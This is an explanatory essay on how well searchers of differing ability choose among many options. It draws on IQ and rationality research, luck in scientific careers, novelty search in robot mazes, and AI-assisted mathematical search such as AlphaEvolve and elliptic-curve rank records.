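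Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, and each is either good or bad, so there are eight possible worlds. Whichever two options a searcher with two tries tests, both are bad in two of the eight worlds, so it finds a good option in the other six. Using the first result to choose the second try makes no difference, because if A is bad, four worlds remain, and B and C are each good in two of them.

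A single regularity among the options is enough to make some searchers better than others. Suppose options A, B and C stand in a row and none is worse than the one to its left. Only four of the eight worlds fit this rule: all three options are bad, only C is good, B and C are good, or all three are good. A searcher that knows the rule starts with C and finds a good option on the first try in three of these four worlds, while one that starts with A does so in only one.

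The theorem's average gives every possible pattern of scores the same weight, and almost all of those patterns are noise, in which knowing the scores of a million options doesn't help predict the next one. Practical problems usually have more structure. For example, the lengths of all 6 × 10^16 routes through 20 cities are sums of distances from the same table of just 190. A method that exploits this overlap between routes can beat blind guessing on almost any real map.

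### What hardness guarantees

If P ≠ NP, every fast method for an NP-hard problem fails to find the exact answer in some cases, whoever designed it. For Max-Cut and many similar problems, there is also a limit to how close to the best answer a fast method can be guaranteed to get. A superintelligence would therefore be unable to guarantee finding the best choice quickly in every large option space.

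A more capable searcher may have a large advantage even on computationally hard problems. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson observes that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. To outdo people, he argues, machines would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Nothing in complexity theory shows that human heuristics are close to the best possible.

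Researchers have to estimate the room for improvement separately for each problem. For the world tour, they know it is below 0.05% because they can compare the best known tour with a proved lower bound. Engineers can seldom calculate such a bound for a turbine or a vaccine, and for a research programme nobody can even write down the function to maximise. In those cases, researchers have to infer the size of a more capable searcher's advantage by comparing its choices with those of less capable searchers.

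## Do people who score higher on intelligence tests choose better among many options?

For decades, psychologists have compared more and less capable people by giving them an intelligence test and a separate task that shows how well they choose. No other kind of searcher has had its intelligence and its choices measured separately for so long.

### Packing a knapsack

In the knapsack problem, each item has a value and a weight, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. The problem is NP-hard in general, but people can attempt small cases. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems* (Murawski and Bossaerts, 2016), 20 people attempted eight cases twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. Each case had 10 or 12 items, so there were at most 4,096 possible sets.

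Participants found the best set in 37% of attempts. They tried only 14 different sets on average, and 14 random picks would have succeeded about 10% of the time, so they searched with some skill. They tended to start with the items worth the most for their weight and then look for improvements.

The most successful participant found the best set in 56% of attempts and the least successful in 6%. Participants differed much less in the value of the sets they chose. The average choice was worth 97.4% as much as the best possible set, and individual averages ranged from 89% to 99%. Searching better therefore helped a lot if only the best set would do, but not much if any good set was acceptable.

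People seldom removed an item they had added early, so a poor start tended to persist. Of those who found the best set on their first attempt, 31% missed it on the second, which suggests that many hadn't known they had found it. They could see what a set was worth but not whether another set was worth more. Participants also differed in which sets they visited. The average participant visited 3.6% of the possible sets, while all 20 together visited 42%, and in every case at least one person found the best set quickly. The group could have done much better by pooling its results.

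Murawski and Bossaerts did not measure intelligence. They suspect that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, explains some of the differences, because the harder cases required people to consider replacing several items at once. Extra effort alone is not enough. In *Not so smart?*, an experiment with the same eight cases, so-called smart drugs increased people's effort but lowered its quality.

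The difficulty of the case matters too. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) gave people 40 seconds to decide whether a route within a given length limit could connect 20 cities. Individual accuracy ranged from 76% to 93%. The gap between the limit and the shortest possible route explained 74% of the differences in average accuracy between cases, and cases with narrow gaps were the hardest to judge. Other participants solved knapsack or logic problems, but each person worked on only one type, so the results can't show whether people who are good at route problems are also good at knapsack problems.

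### Controlling a simulated system

The largest body of evidence that includes both measurements comes from simulations. A participant might run an imaginary factory in which each control affects several outcomes, and has to work out how the system behaves while steering it towards a goal. *Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants in total. The average correlation between intelligence and skill at these tasks was 0.43. Researchers had previously suggested everything from no connection to the two being the same thing. The correlation didn't depend significantly on how researchers had measured intelligence, but it was highest for the newest kind of simulation test.

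A correlation of 1 would mean that test scores predicted performance perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they didn't help predict it. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that the scores account for, where variance is a measure of how much people differ. With a correlation of 0.4, the scores account for 16% of the variance, and everything else, including knowledge, effort and luck, accounts for the other 84%.

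Suppose intelligence scores and task scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.4. Of two people picked at random, the one with the higher intelligence score will do better on the task about 63% of the time. Someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, still has a 19% chance of doing worse than the average person. Other things being equal, an employer choosing between two candidates should prefer the higher scorer, but would often choose the one who does worse on the task.

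These figures describe performance on a whole task, and a single choice is usually noisier. The advantage accumulates over many choices. For example, suppose intelligence correlates at only 0.2 with the quality of any one choice, and the quality of any two choices correlates at 0.1. Intelligence would then correlate at 0.46 with the average quality of a person's choices over ten choices.

### Biases that intelligence tests barely predict

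Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has argued for years that intelligence tests leave out an important part of good thinking. In *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014), he and Richard West define rationality as acting effectively toward one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. They report correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and many tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning, so intelligence accounts for about 4% to 12% of the variance in those test scores.

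Some errors had almost no connection with intelligence. University students who scored higher were about as prone as the others to myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, found the same for framing effects, in which people respond differently to equivalent descriptions. These results came from experiments in which each participant saw only one version of a problem. Someone who reads that an operation has a 90% survival rate, for example, can't compare that with the other version, a 10% death rate.

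Stanovich and West distinguish failures to think from gaps in knowledge. When told that a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and that the bat costs £1 more than the ball, many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard said that the ball cost 10 pence. A quick check would have shown that it costs 5. Other mistakes come from not knowing a method. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease, but the most common answer is 95%.

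Myside bias makes people worse at judging which research projects to pursue. A clever scientist may have better ideas than a colleague but be just as reluctant to give up a favourite one that is failing.

### How much the correlations understate

Unreliable tests can make the observed correlation lower than the true one. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the observed correlation will be only 0.3. According to *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, some tests of bias have unsatisfactory reliability. The knapsack scores were also noisy. With 16 attempts each, equally skilled participants would have had success rates with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 11 or 12 percentage points through luck alone.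 The observed standard deviation was 16 percentage points.

Many studies also use university students, whose intelligence varies less than that of the general population. A correlation of 0.4 in the population falls to about 0.21 in a group with half the usual spread of ability. Ordinary tests can also fail to detect differences among the highest scorers. Benbow (2009) points out that the top 1% runs from an IQ of about 137 to over 200, more than a third of the whole range, but college entrance exams are too easy to separate people within it.

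Stanovich and West reply that correcting for both problems still leaves plenty of room for intelligent people to be irrational. Better measurements support them on this point, but also show a correlation between intelligence and rationality much stronger than 0.2. For *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (2021), Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues gave 331 people of widely varying ability several tests of rationality and several of intelligence. They used a statistical model to separate what the tests had in common from measurement error, and found a correlation of 0.54.

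Stanovich's own test of rationality has 20 parts. Ritchie (2017) pointed out in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient* that its overall score correlated at 0.695 with a short set of verbal ability tests. Adding up many parts averages out some of the noise in each one.

| What researchers compared with intelligence | Correlation | Share of variance | Higher scorer of a random pair does better |
|---|---|---|---|
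| Single types of reasoning task (Stanovich and West) | 0.20 to 0.35 | 4% to 12% | 56% to 61% |
| Control of simulated systems (Stadler and colleagues) | 0.43 | 19% | 64% |
| Common factor in rationality tests (Burgoyne and colleagues) | 0.54 | 29% | 68% |
| Full rationality test (Ritchie) | 0.70 | 48% | 74% |

The last column assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Even at 0.70, the higher scorer loses about a quarter of the comparisons.

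These correlations don't by themselves show that intelligence causes better answers, since a good education might produce both. *IQ, genes, and miscalibrated expectations* (2025) used genetic variants linked to IQ to test for a causal effect on the accuracy of people's expectations. Parents pass on these variants largely at random, a little like treatments assigned in a trial. The results again linked higher IQ to greater accuracy, which supports a causal effect if the variants affect expectations only through IQ.

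Researchers also have to distinguish a bad choice from an unusual preference. A person who turns down a risky bet with a high average payoff may dislike risk. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies and found that lower ability was associated with more errors but not with a different taste for risk.

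### What experts know

Much of the skill in a particular field comes from experience. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research on human experts and divides their skill into two parts: a large store of remembered patterns, like a chess grandmaster's, and the ability to use this knowledge to simulate what would happen if they acted. Novices are more likely to deliberate over all the options and often still choose badly because they don't know what is relevant.

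Sotala gives the example of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He recognised that the scene didn't fit the pattern of a kitchen fire before he could explain why. Someone more intelligent but without that experience might have had no reason to leave.

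Such patterns are specific to a subject, so practice at fighting fires won't necessarily improve someone's chess. People also need feedback to learn from practice. Sotala reproduces a list of professions in which experts perform well, including weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters, and another in which they perform badly, including court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new situation each time and may never find out. Both lists include professions that attract able people, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

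Some methods work across subjects. In a large forecasting contest that Sotala describes, the best participants, called superforecasters, had no special expertise on most of the questions. They broke each question into the different ways an event could happen and investigated each one separately. In the first year their average error score was 0.25, against 0.37 for other participants, where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. A forecaster would score about 0.25 by always giving 65% to the outcome that then happened, and 0.37 by giving it 57%. People picked for good results have probably had some luck, so their results usually get worse afterwards, but the superforecasters' average error fell to 0.07 in the second year. The questions had changed, so the size of the improvement is hard to interpret.

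### Very high scorers

Studies that follow gifted children into adulthood give the best evidence that differences in ability matter even among the most able. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people for more than 25 years. All had been in the top 1% of ability and had taken a university entrance test in mathematics by the age of 13. The higher their early scores, the more likely they were to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This was true within each group of people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so better qualifications don't fully explain the higher scorers' success. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) add that similar findings hold after allowing for the quality of the university.

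Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed 320 people whose mathematical or verbal reasoning had put them in the top one in 10,000 before they were 13. At 38, according to Thompson (2016), 44% had doctorates and 15% held at least one patent, compared with about 1% of the general population.

A fifteenfold difference is consistent with the modest correlations in the table, because a modest correlation can make a very large difference to rare achievements. If whatever leads to a patent follows a bell curve and only the top 1% of people get one, a correlation of about 0.35 with ability is enough to give this group a rate of 15%. Even so, 85% of this group had no patent. Patents are an imperfect measure of good choices, because they depend on people's careers and resources, and many are worth little.

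### From people to machines

These correlations depend on how much people differ in ability, and Yudkowsky argued that the human range is narrow compared with what is possible. If ability varied five times as much as it does among people, and each extra unit of ability still brought the same average gain, a correlation of 0.4 would rise to 0.91. The more able of two randomly chosen searchers would then do better about 86% of the time, up from 63%. But the gains may not stay the same. In the knapsack experiment, even a perfect searcher could improve on the value of the average choice by only 2.7%. Forecasting may leave more room for improvement, and Sotala notes that the existence of limits on prediction is no reason to think people are near them.

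Human test scores predict other abilities partly because human brains share the same bottlenecks. Burgoyne and colleagues found that working memory and attention control correlated with rationality at 0.44 and 0.49. Computers have different bottlenecks. Murawski and Bossaerts calculate that a standard exact method for one of their knapsack cases needs about 109 bits of memory, which is far more than a person can hold in mind but easy for a phone to store. A simple program can therefore find the best knapsack every time without any general ability.

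A machine's test scores may also come from training on similar problems, in which case they are weaker evidence of its other abilities than the same scores would be for a person. Patel argues that AI systems are improving through training on specific valuable tasks, such as coding, and that this isn't strongly related to the skills that bring people power. A system with a gifted mathematician's scores could therefore be much better or much worse at choosing research projects than a person with those scores, and we can't determine which from the correlations found in people.

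The need for feedback is more likely to carry over. Sotala observes that machine learning, like human expertise, works by finding regularities that predict what will happen. The value of searching in different places should also carry over. Twenty people covered about 12 times as much of the knapsack space as one person because they searched differently. Twenty copies of one program could lose most of that advantage if they all tried the same sets.

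## How much of discovery is luck?

When people call a discovery lucky, they may mean that the searcher had only a small chance of making it, or that nothing the searcher was doing could have led to it. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a searcher who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A heuristic that makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed raises this to more than 99.99%, and so would making ten times as many attempts. Luck still plays a part because nobody can predict which attempt will succeed, but ability and effort can change the overall chance of success.

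If the searcher's concepts exclude the answer, p is zero, and a million attempts of the same kind are no better than one. Kruel's claim that genuine novelty needs luck could refer to either case, and a searcher can't easily tell which case applies. A laboratory that initially thinks p is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 10,000 should, after 10,000 failures, put the probability that p is zero at 73%. It would need about 30,000 failures to reach 95%.

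Adding searchers helps supply a missing concept only if the new ones think differently from the rest. If ten groups each have an independent 20% chance of having the concepts a discovery requires, there is an 89% chance that at least one group has them, but if the ten groups are identical copies, the chance stays at 20%.

### What scientific careers show

Career records give some idea of how much the chance of success varies between people. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examined 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations over ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career, after Yale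 had forced him to retire.

Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first, but this timing depended on when they published most. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same. They found no sign that quality rose before the best paper or stayed higher after it.

This doesn't mean that all physicists have the same chances. If every paper drew its citations from one common distribution, people would differ only in how many papers they wrote, and that model failed to fit the data because some people wrote highly cited papers again and again. Sinatra and colleagues therefore gave each scientist a constant factor, Q:

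citations of a paper = Q × luck.

Each paper's luck comes from the same distribution, whoever wrote the paper. Taking logarithms turns the product of luck and Q into a sum, so their variances add. The fitted variance was 0.93 for luck and 0.21 for Q, so luck accounts for 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.21), or 82%, of the variance between individual papers.

Luck dominates the fate of any one paper, but much of it averages out over a career. If everyone wrote 50 papers, the variance of their average luck would be only 0.93 / 50, or about 0.02, and Q would account for 92% of the variance in their averages. Q also greatly affects the chance of an exceptional paper. Only 5% of the physicists ever had a paper reach 200 citations. Under the fitted distribution, a paper has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching that number if the scientist's Q is 4.0, one standard deviation above the middle, and about a 1 in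 39,000 chance if it is 1.6, one standard deviation below.

Writing more papers does little to make up for a low Q. Sinatra and colleagues calculate that a scientist with a Q of 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers to expect one of them to get 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 who writes as many can expect their best paper to get 250. Doubling their output would add seven citations to the first scientist's best paper and more than 50 to the second's.

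Q was fairly stable. For 95% of the 823 scientists with at least 50 papers, early and late Q differed no more than expected by chance. Q also distinguished Nobel laureates better than total citations did. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies the model by letting a person's level rise temporarily.

"Luck" here covers everything that varies between one person's papers, including a deliberate decision to attempt something ambitious one year and something routine the next. Q may reflect education, institution or the size of a field as well as ability, and Sinatra and colleagues could not say where the differences came from. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) produced similar patterns by simulating scientists with no differences in talent. They copied citations from one another's papers, and were more likely to copy those of authors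 who already had many. Each simulation had 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist wrote three or more of the 25 most-cited papers, which would happen about 0.2% of the time if every paper had an equal chance of being among them.

Simkin found 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a major award in mathematics, among the most-cited 1% of mathematicians, so he doesn't conclude that citations are meaningless. But Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, wasn't in that 1%. Citations are therefore a poor record of who made the great discoveries, and the 82% figure is a better description of what happens to papers than of discovery.

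The figure also depends on whom researchers compare. In *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra applied the model to more than four million people in film, music, books and science. Luck accounted for slightly more than half of the variance in every field, including 51.7% in theoretical computer science and 55.5% in astronomy. Luck's share may have been larger among the 2,887 physicists because they had all lasted 20 years in the profession and so probably differed less in ability.

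The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton had earlier proposed an equal-odds rule, under which each work a person produces has about the same chance of success, so people who produce more have more successes and more failures. Janosov and colleagues use that name for the random timing of a person's best work. The Q model is consistent with Simonton's rule within one career, but in the model people with different values of Q have different odds of success.

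Some evidence suggests that how much researchers publish has little to do with the quality of their work. *Most researchers would receive more recognition if assessed by article-level metrics* reports a correlation of only 0.08 between the number of papers people publish a year and their citation statistics. Prolific authors do have higher top scores, but *And, not or* shows that the maximum tends to rise with the number of papers even when scores are drawn at random. If the same holds for machines, a system that makes ten times as many attempts of the same quality can expect ten times as many successes, unless discoveries get harder to find as it goes along.

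### Discoveries made more than once

Two people often make the same discovery independently, which would be rare if discovery needed one person's extraordinary luck. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* cites a list of nearly 150 cases that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled in 1922. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for telephone patents on the same day.

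The sociologist Robert Merton proposed in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, made independently by more than one person, and that those made only once need explaining. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, Merton saw these singletons as discoveries that others would have made if someone had not made them first, and cited as evidence the anxiety about priority among scientists, who hurry because they expect someone else to get there.

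It is hard to test what would have happened if a discoverer had failed, but one of Merton's examples comes close to such a test. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and that other scientists made them again. His work could not have helped them, so the discoveries can't have depended on his particular mind.

Multiples can be common even if discovery depends a good deal on luck. Suppose 10,000 scientists each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a certain discovery in a given decade, and don't hear about one another's success in time to stop working on it. The expected number of discoverers is one. There is a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that exactly one scientist does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. If many discoveries had these odds, about 42% of those made would be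 multiples, yet scientists would miss more than a third of the discoveries within their reach that decade.

If a discovery of this kind is missed, somebody will probably make it later, so luck affects who makes it and when more than whether anyone does. But a list of multiples can't include ideas that nobody has had, so it can't show how many discoveries have a p of zero for everyone now alive.

Merton's theory allows for exceptional ability. Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* quotes his remark that a genius is "merely an efficient source of insight". On this view, a superintelligence might mostly make discoveries that people would have made later. That would be a large advantage if it made many of them much earlier.

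### Recognising an accident

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to his laboratory at St Mary's Hospital in London and found that mould had contaminated a dish of staphylococcus bacteria. The colonies near the mould were dissolving. Fleming hadn't planned this, but he was unusually well prepared to notice it. In 1921 he had discovered lysozyme, a substance in tears and mucus that dissolves some bacteria, so he knew that living things could produce such substances and had seen their effect. He grew the mould, tested the liquid around it on other bacteria and named the active substance penicillin.

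The probability of a discovery like Fleming's is the chance that the accident happens multiplied by the chance that whoever sees it recognises its importance. Fleming could increase the first chance only by keeping more dishes, but his knowledge had greatly increased the second. A technician who threw out every mouldy dish as spoiled could have had a thousand such accidents and discovered nothing. Several nineteenth-century researchers had seen moulds suppress bacteria, but their observations had not led to a drug.

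Fleming did not produce a usable medicine either. A team at Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified penicillin about ten years later and showed in 1940 that it protected infected mice. Luck had helped to supply the idea that microbes could make such drugs. Once researchers had that idea, further discoveries depended on p and n and no longer required an accident. In 1943 Selman Waksman's laboratory found streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis, by systematically testing soil microbes.

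### When the goal misleads the search

A search can also fail because its evaluator rewards the wrong steps. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley call an objective deceptive if it misleads the search by "actively pointing the wrong way", a phrase quoted in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012). They studied the problem with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot using six sensors for the distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal.

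An evolutionary program tried out many networks, selected some of them and copied these with random changes. It began with simple networks and let them grow. In the ordinary version, the program favoured robots that finished close to the goal. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignored the goal except to check whether a robot had reached it. It gave each robot the score

novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points of other robots,

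where the other robots included current ones and a selection of earlier ones. A robot scored well by finishing where few others had. In a third version, the program selected networks at random.

| Maze | Runs solved when rewarding closeness to the goal | Runs solved when rewarding novelty | Runs solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
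| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average and the goal-driven program needed 56,334. The hard maze has a dead end that is close to the goal in a straight line, while the real route first leads away from the goal. The goal-driven program discarded robots that started along the real route and kept refining those that got stuck. Novelty search soon ran out of new places for robots to finish in the dead end, and after that only robots that went elsewhere scored well.

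This partly supports Kruel's suggestion that a distractible mind may find what a focused optimiser misses. The focused program did miss the route, but random selection hardly did better. Novelty search succeeded because it recorded where robots had finished and used that record to avoid repeating the same endpoints.

A searcher that understood the maze could do better still, because it could measure the remaining distance along the corridors, and closeness to the goal would then be a reliable guide. But calculating that distance takes a map, and researchers working on an open problem rarely have one. Stanley illustrates this with a picture of a skull that people had reached by selecting computer-generated images. A program that tried to recreate it by favouring whatever looked most like a skull got terrible results after 30,000 generations. The pictures that led to the skull did not look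 like one, and people had chosen them because they found them interesting for other reasons. Stanley argues that a better judge of resemblance would have made the program do worse.

Novelty search depends on limits set from outside the search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from a maze, robots could score well by wandering in ever more directions across the empty space outside. Cuccu and Gomez likewise found that novelty alone had no advantage over goal-driven selection in a task with a much larger solution space. But a larger space doesn't always slow novelty search much. In the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of only its finishing point. This gave 400 numbers to vary, yet novelty search still solved the maze without a significant loss of speed. The program tried simple networks first, and these can't produce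 every possible path.

The results also depend on how novelty is measured. When Lehman and Stanley described robots only by their distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because two robots on opposite sides of the goal could look identical. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that measures unrelated to the task can also make the method perform poorly. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* points out that choosing a suitable measure takes prior knowledge. In the maze, the designers knew that location was what mattered. A chemist trying to make new molecules would have to decide whether novelty meant a new shape, colour or effect on cells.

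Later tests confirmed that abandoning the goal can help in a confined space. In the most deceptive maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), goal-driven search succeeded in none of 100 runs and novelty search in 48. A related method, which rewards robots for departing from what earlier trends predict, succeeded in 67. But according to *AI-GAs* (2019), novelty alone is unlikely to reproduce the growth of complexity in life on Earth. Many researchers now combine the search for novelty with the pursuit of a goal. The quality-diversity methods in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (2025) look for many kinds of solution and try to improve each kind, so an unpromising one can survive long enough to lead to something better.

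### Choosing experiments at random

Scientists usually choose an experiment because a theory makes it seem worthwhile. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman (2021) used simulations to test whether this helps. In the simulated worlds, each observation had 20 or 100 measurable properties and belonged to one of 2, 10 or 30 clusters. In each experiment, a simulated scientist set one property and measured others. The scientist's theory was a small neural network that compressed the observations into a few numbers and reconstructed them from those numbers. A better theory was one with smaller reconstruction errors.

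Some of the simulated scientists tried to confirm their theory by experimenting close to an observation it explained well. Others tried to falsify it by experimenting close to an observation it explained badly. A third group experimented where two scientists' theories disagreed, a fourth looked for observations unlike any they already had, and a fifth chose experiments at random. Across 9,060 simulations, the random experimenters ended up with the theories that best described the world as a whole. Novelty seekers came second because their data were unrepresentative, and those seeking confirmation came last.

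The scientists could not have noticed this from their own results. On the data they had collected themselves, the confirmers' theories did best, and those of the random experimenters and novelty seekers did worst. Using theories to choose experiments led to observations that were easier to explain. Starting the scientists with better theories, based on up to 100 random observations each, did not change the ranking.

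A commenter on a blog post about the paper described a disagreement among game theorists over whether people's choices match a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each side ran experiments that supported its view, and could find games that suited it because the number of possible games is immense. This gave researchers the idea of testing the equilibrium's predictions on randomly selected games.

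The simulations are less convincing as a guide to finding a rare and valuable option. The score rewarded an accurate picture of the whole world, for which a representative sample is ideal. Someone looking for one effective drug among millions of molecules doesn't need to describe the rest accurately, and choosing at random leaves them with the original, very small p. The theory-driven scientists also ran nine in ten of their experiments near earlier observations and chose the rest at random. Real theories can direct researchers far from any existing data, as when they used general relativity to predict how much the sun would bend starlight. Dubova and colleagues accept that deliberate sampling can speed up learning when the researcher already understands the problem accurately, but warn that it misleads when the assumptions are wrong.

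In the blog post itself, *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), Jessica Hullman raises the more basic objection that choosing at random requires at least an implicit theory of what there is to choose from. To test randomly chosen kinds of chart, a researcher must first decide which kinds are possible, which tasks people might use them for and which people to recruit. Dubova replied in the comments that perfectly theory-neutral experiments are probably unachievable, though she doubted that perfect falsification is achievable either. The paper adds that scientists can still choose between more and less theory-driven experiments.

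A researcher who chooses at random from a list of properties can't find the one that matters if it isn't on the list. This problem doesn't arise in the simulations because the program fixes the list in advance, but a real researcher has to draw it up.

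## What AI has found where a program can check the answer

When a language model generates the options, nobody has to list them in advance, because any formula or program the model can write can be an option. Most of these may be useless, but if a checker can score them, the useless ones waste only computing time.

### How a model and a checker search together

Suppose the aim is to place five points in a square with sides of length 1 so that the two closest points are as far apart as possible. The search could go like this:

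1. A person writes the checker. It rejects any arrangement with a point outside the square, measures the distance between every pair of points and returns the smallest distance as the score.
2. The model writes a program that places the points, perhaps at equal intervals along a diagonal.
3. The computer runs the program, and the checker gives the arrangement a score of 0.354.
4. The system stores the program with its score. It keeps the best programs and usually some others for variety.
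5. The system shows the model some of the stored programs and asks for a changed version. If the new version puts four points in the corners and one in the centre, it scores 0.707.

The system repeats the last three steps, often thousands of times. The model's edits serve the same purpose as the random changes in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, but a model trained on a lot of mathematics and code is more likely to try something sensible, such as placing points in the corners. The checker can't show that 0.707 is the best possible score, but a short proof can. If we divide the square into four equal smaller squares, at least two of the five points must be in the same one, and no two points in a smaller square are more than 0.707 apart.

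AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, searches in this way. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial in which the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues used it on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. It improved on the best known solutions to 23 of them, matched 36 and fell short on the other eight. The improvements were small, and Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the relevant area might have found any one of them in a few months. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could work in many areas without a career's worth of expertise in each. Some of the 36 solutions it matched may already be the best possible, in which case no searcher could improve on them.

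The programming game TIS-100 allows a comparison between AI and people who had spent a decade finding better programs. Players write programs for an imaginary computer with twelve tiny processors. The game scores each program on its running time, the number of processors it uses and its number of instructions. A faster program may need more instructions, so each puzzle has a frontier of programs that nobody has beaten on one score without doing worse on another.

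Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) gave 16 language models one attempt at each of 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes per puzzle. The models had the game's manual but not the players' results. Together they found 133 new points on the frontiers, including three outright speed records, all on 18 of the puzzles. In 592 attempts at the other 37, no model found anything new. Human players then improved on most of the models' programs within days. The players evidently had the skill to go further, and the models' programs seem to have given them starting points they had missed.

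### Elliptic curves of high rank

People have been searching for unusual elliptic curves for longer. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are whole numbers or fractions. Mathematicians want to find its rational points, which are the points whose coordinates are also whole numbers or fractions. On the curve y² = x³ − 2, one rational point is (3, 5), because 25 = 27 − 2. The straight line that just touches the curve there meets it again at (1.29, 0.383), which is also a rational point. Drawing more lines through the points already found, and reflecting the results in the horizontal axis, produces infinitely many rational points.

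The rank of a curve is the number of independent points needed to generate all its rational points in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. One point is enough for y² = x³ − 2, so its rank is 1. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational points. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record*, almost all elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether the rank has an upper limit.

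Trying random values of A and B is therefore a hopeless way to find a curve of high rank. In 2006 Noam Elkies of Harvard University found a much better way to generate candidates. He was studying K3 surfaces, complicated surfaces that mathematicians can slice into infinitely many curves, much as they can slice a plane into parallel lines. He found a way to slice one of them into elliptic curves that all had a rank of at least 17. The record was 24, so he still needed an exceptional curve from this family to beat it.

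Calculating the rank of every candidate would have taken too long, so Elkies used a heuristic to pick out the promising ones. A standard heuristic counts a curve's solutions in clock arithmetic, on clocks with 5 hours, 7 hours, 11 hours and so on through the prime numbers. Curves with unusually many solutions are more likely to have a high rank. Elkies sifted through millions of curves, worked out the ranks of the best candidates, and found a curve with a rank of at least 28.

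The record then stood for 18 years. Zev Klagsbrun, a mathematician with access to more computing power, wrote faster code and searched tens of trillions of curves in Elkies's family, about a million times as many as before, without finding a higher rank. Later he and Elkies tried slicing the same surface differently. Most of the hundreds of ways to do this were unpromising, but by accident they found one that produced a new family of curves with a guaranteed rank of at least 17. In August 2024 they broke the record with a curve from this family that has a rank of at least 29.

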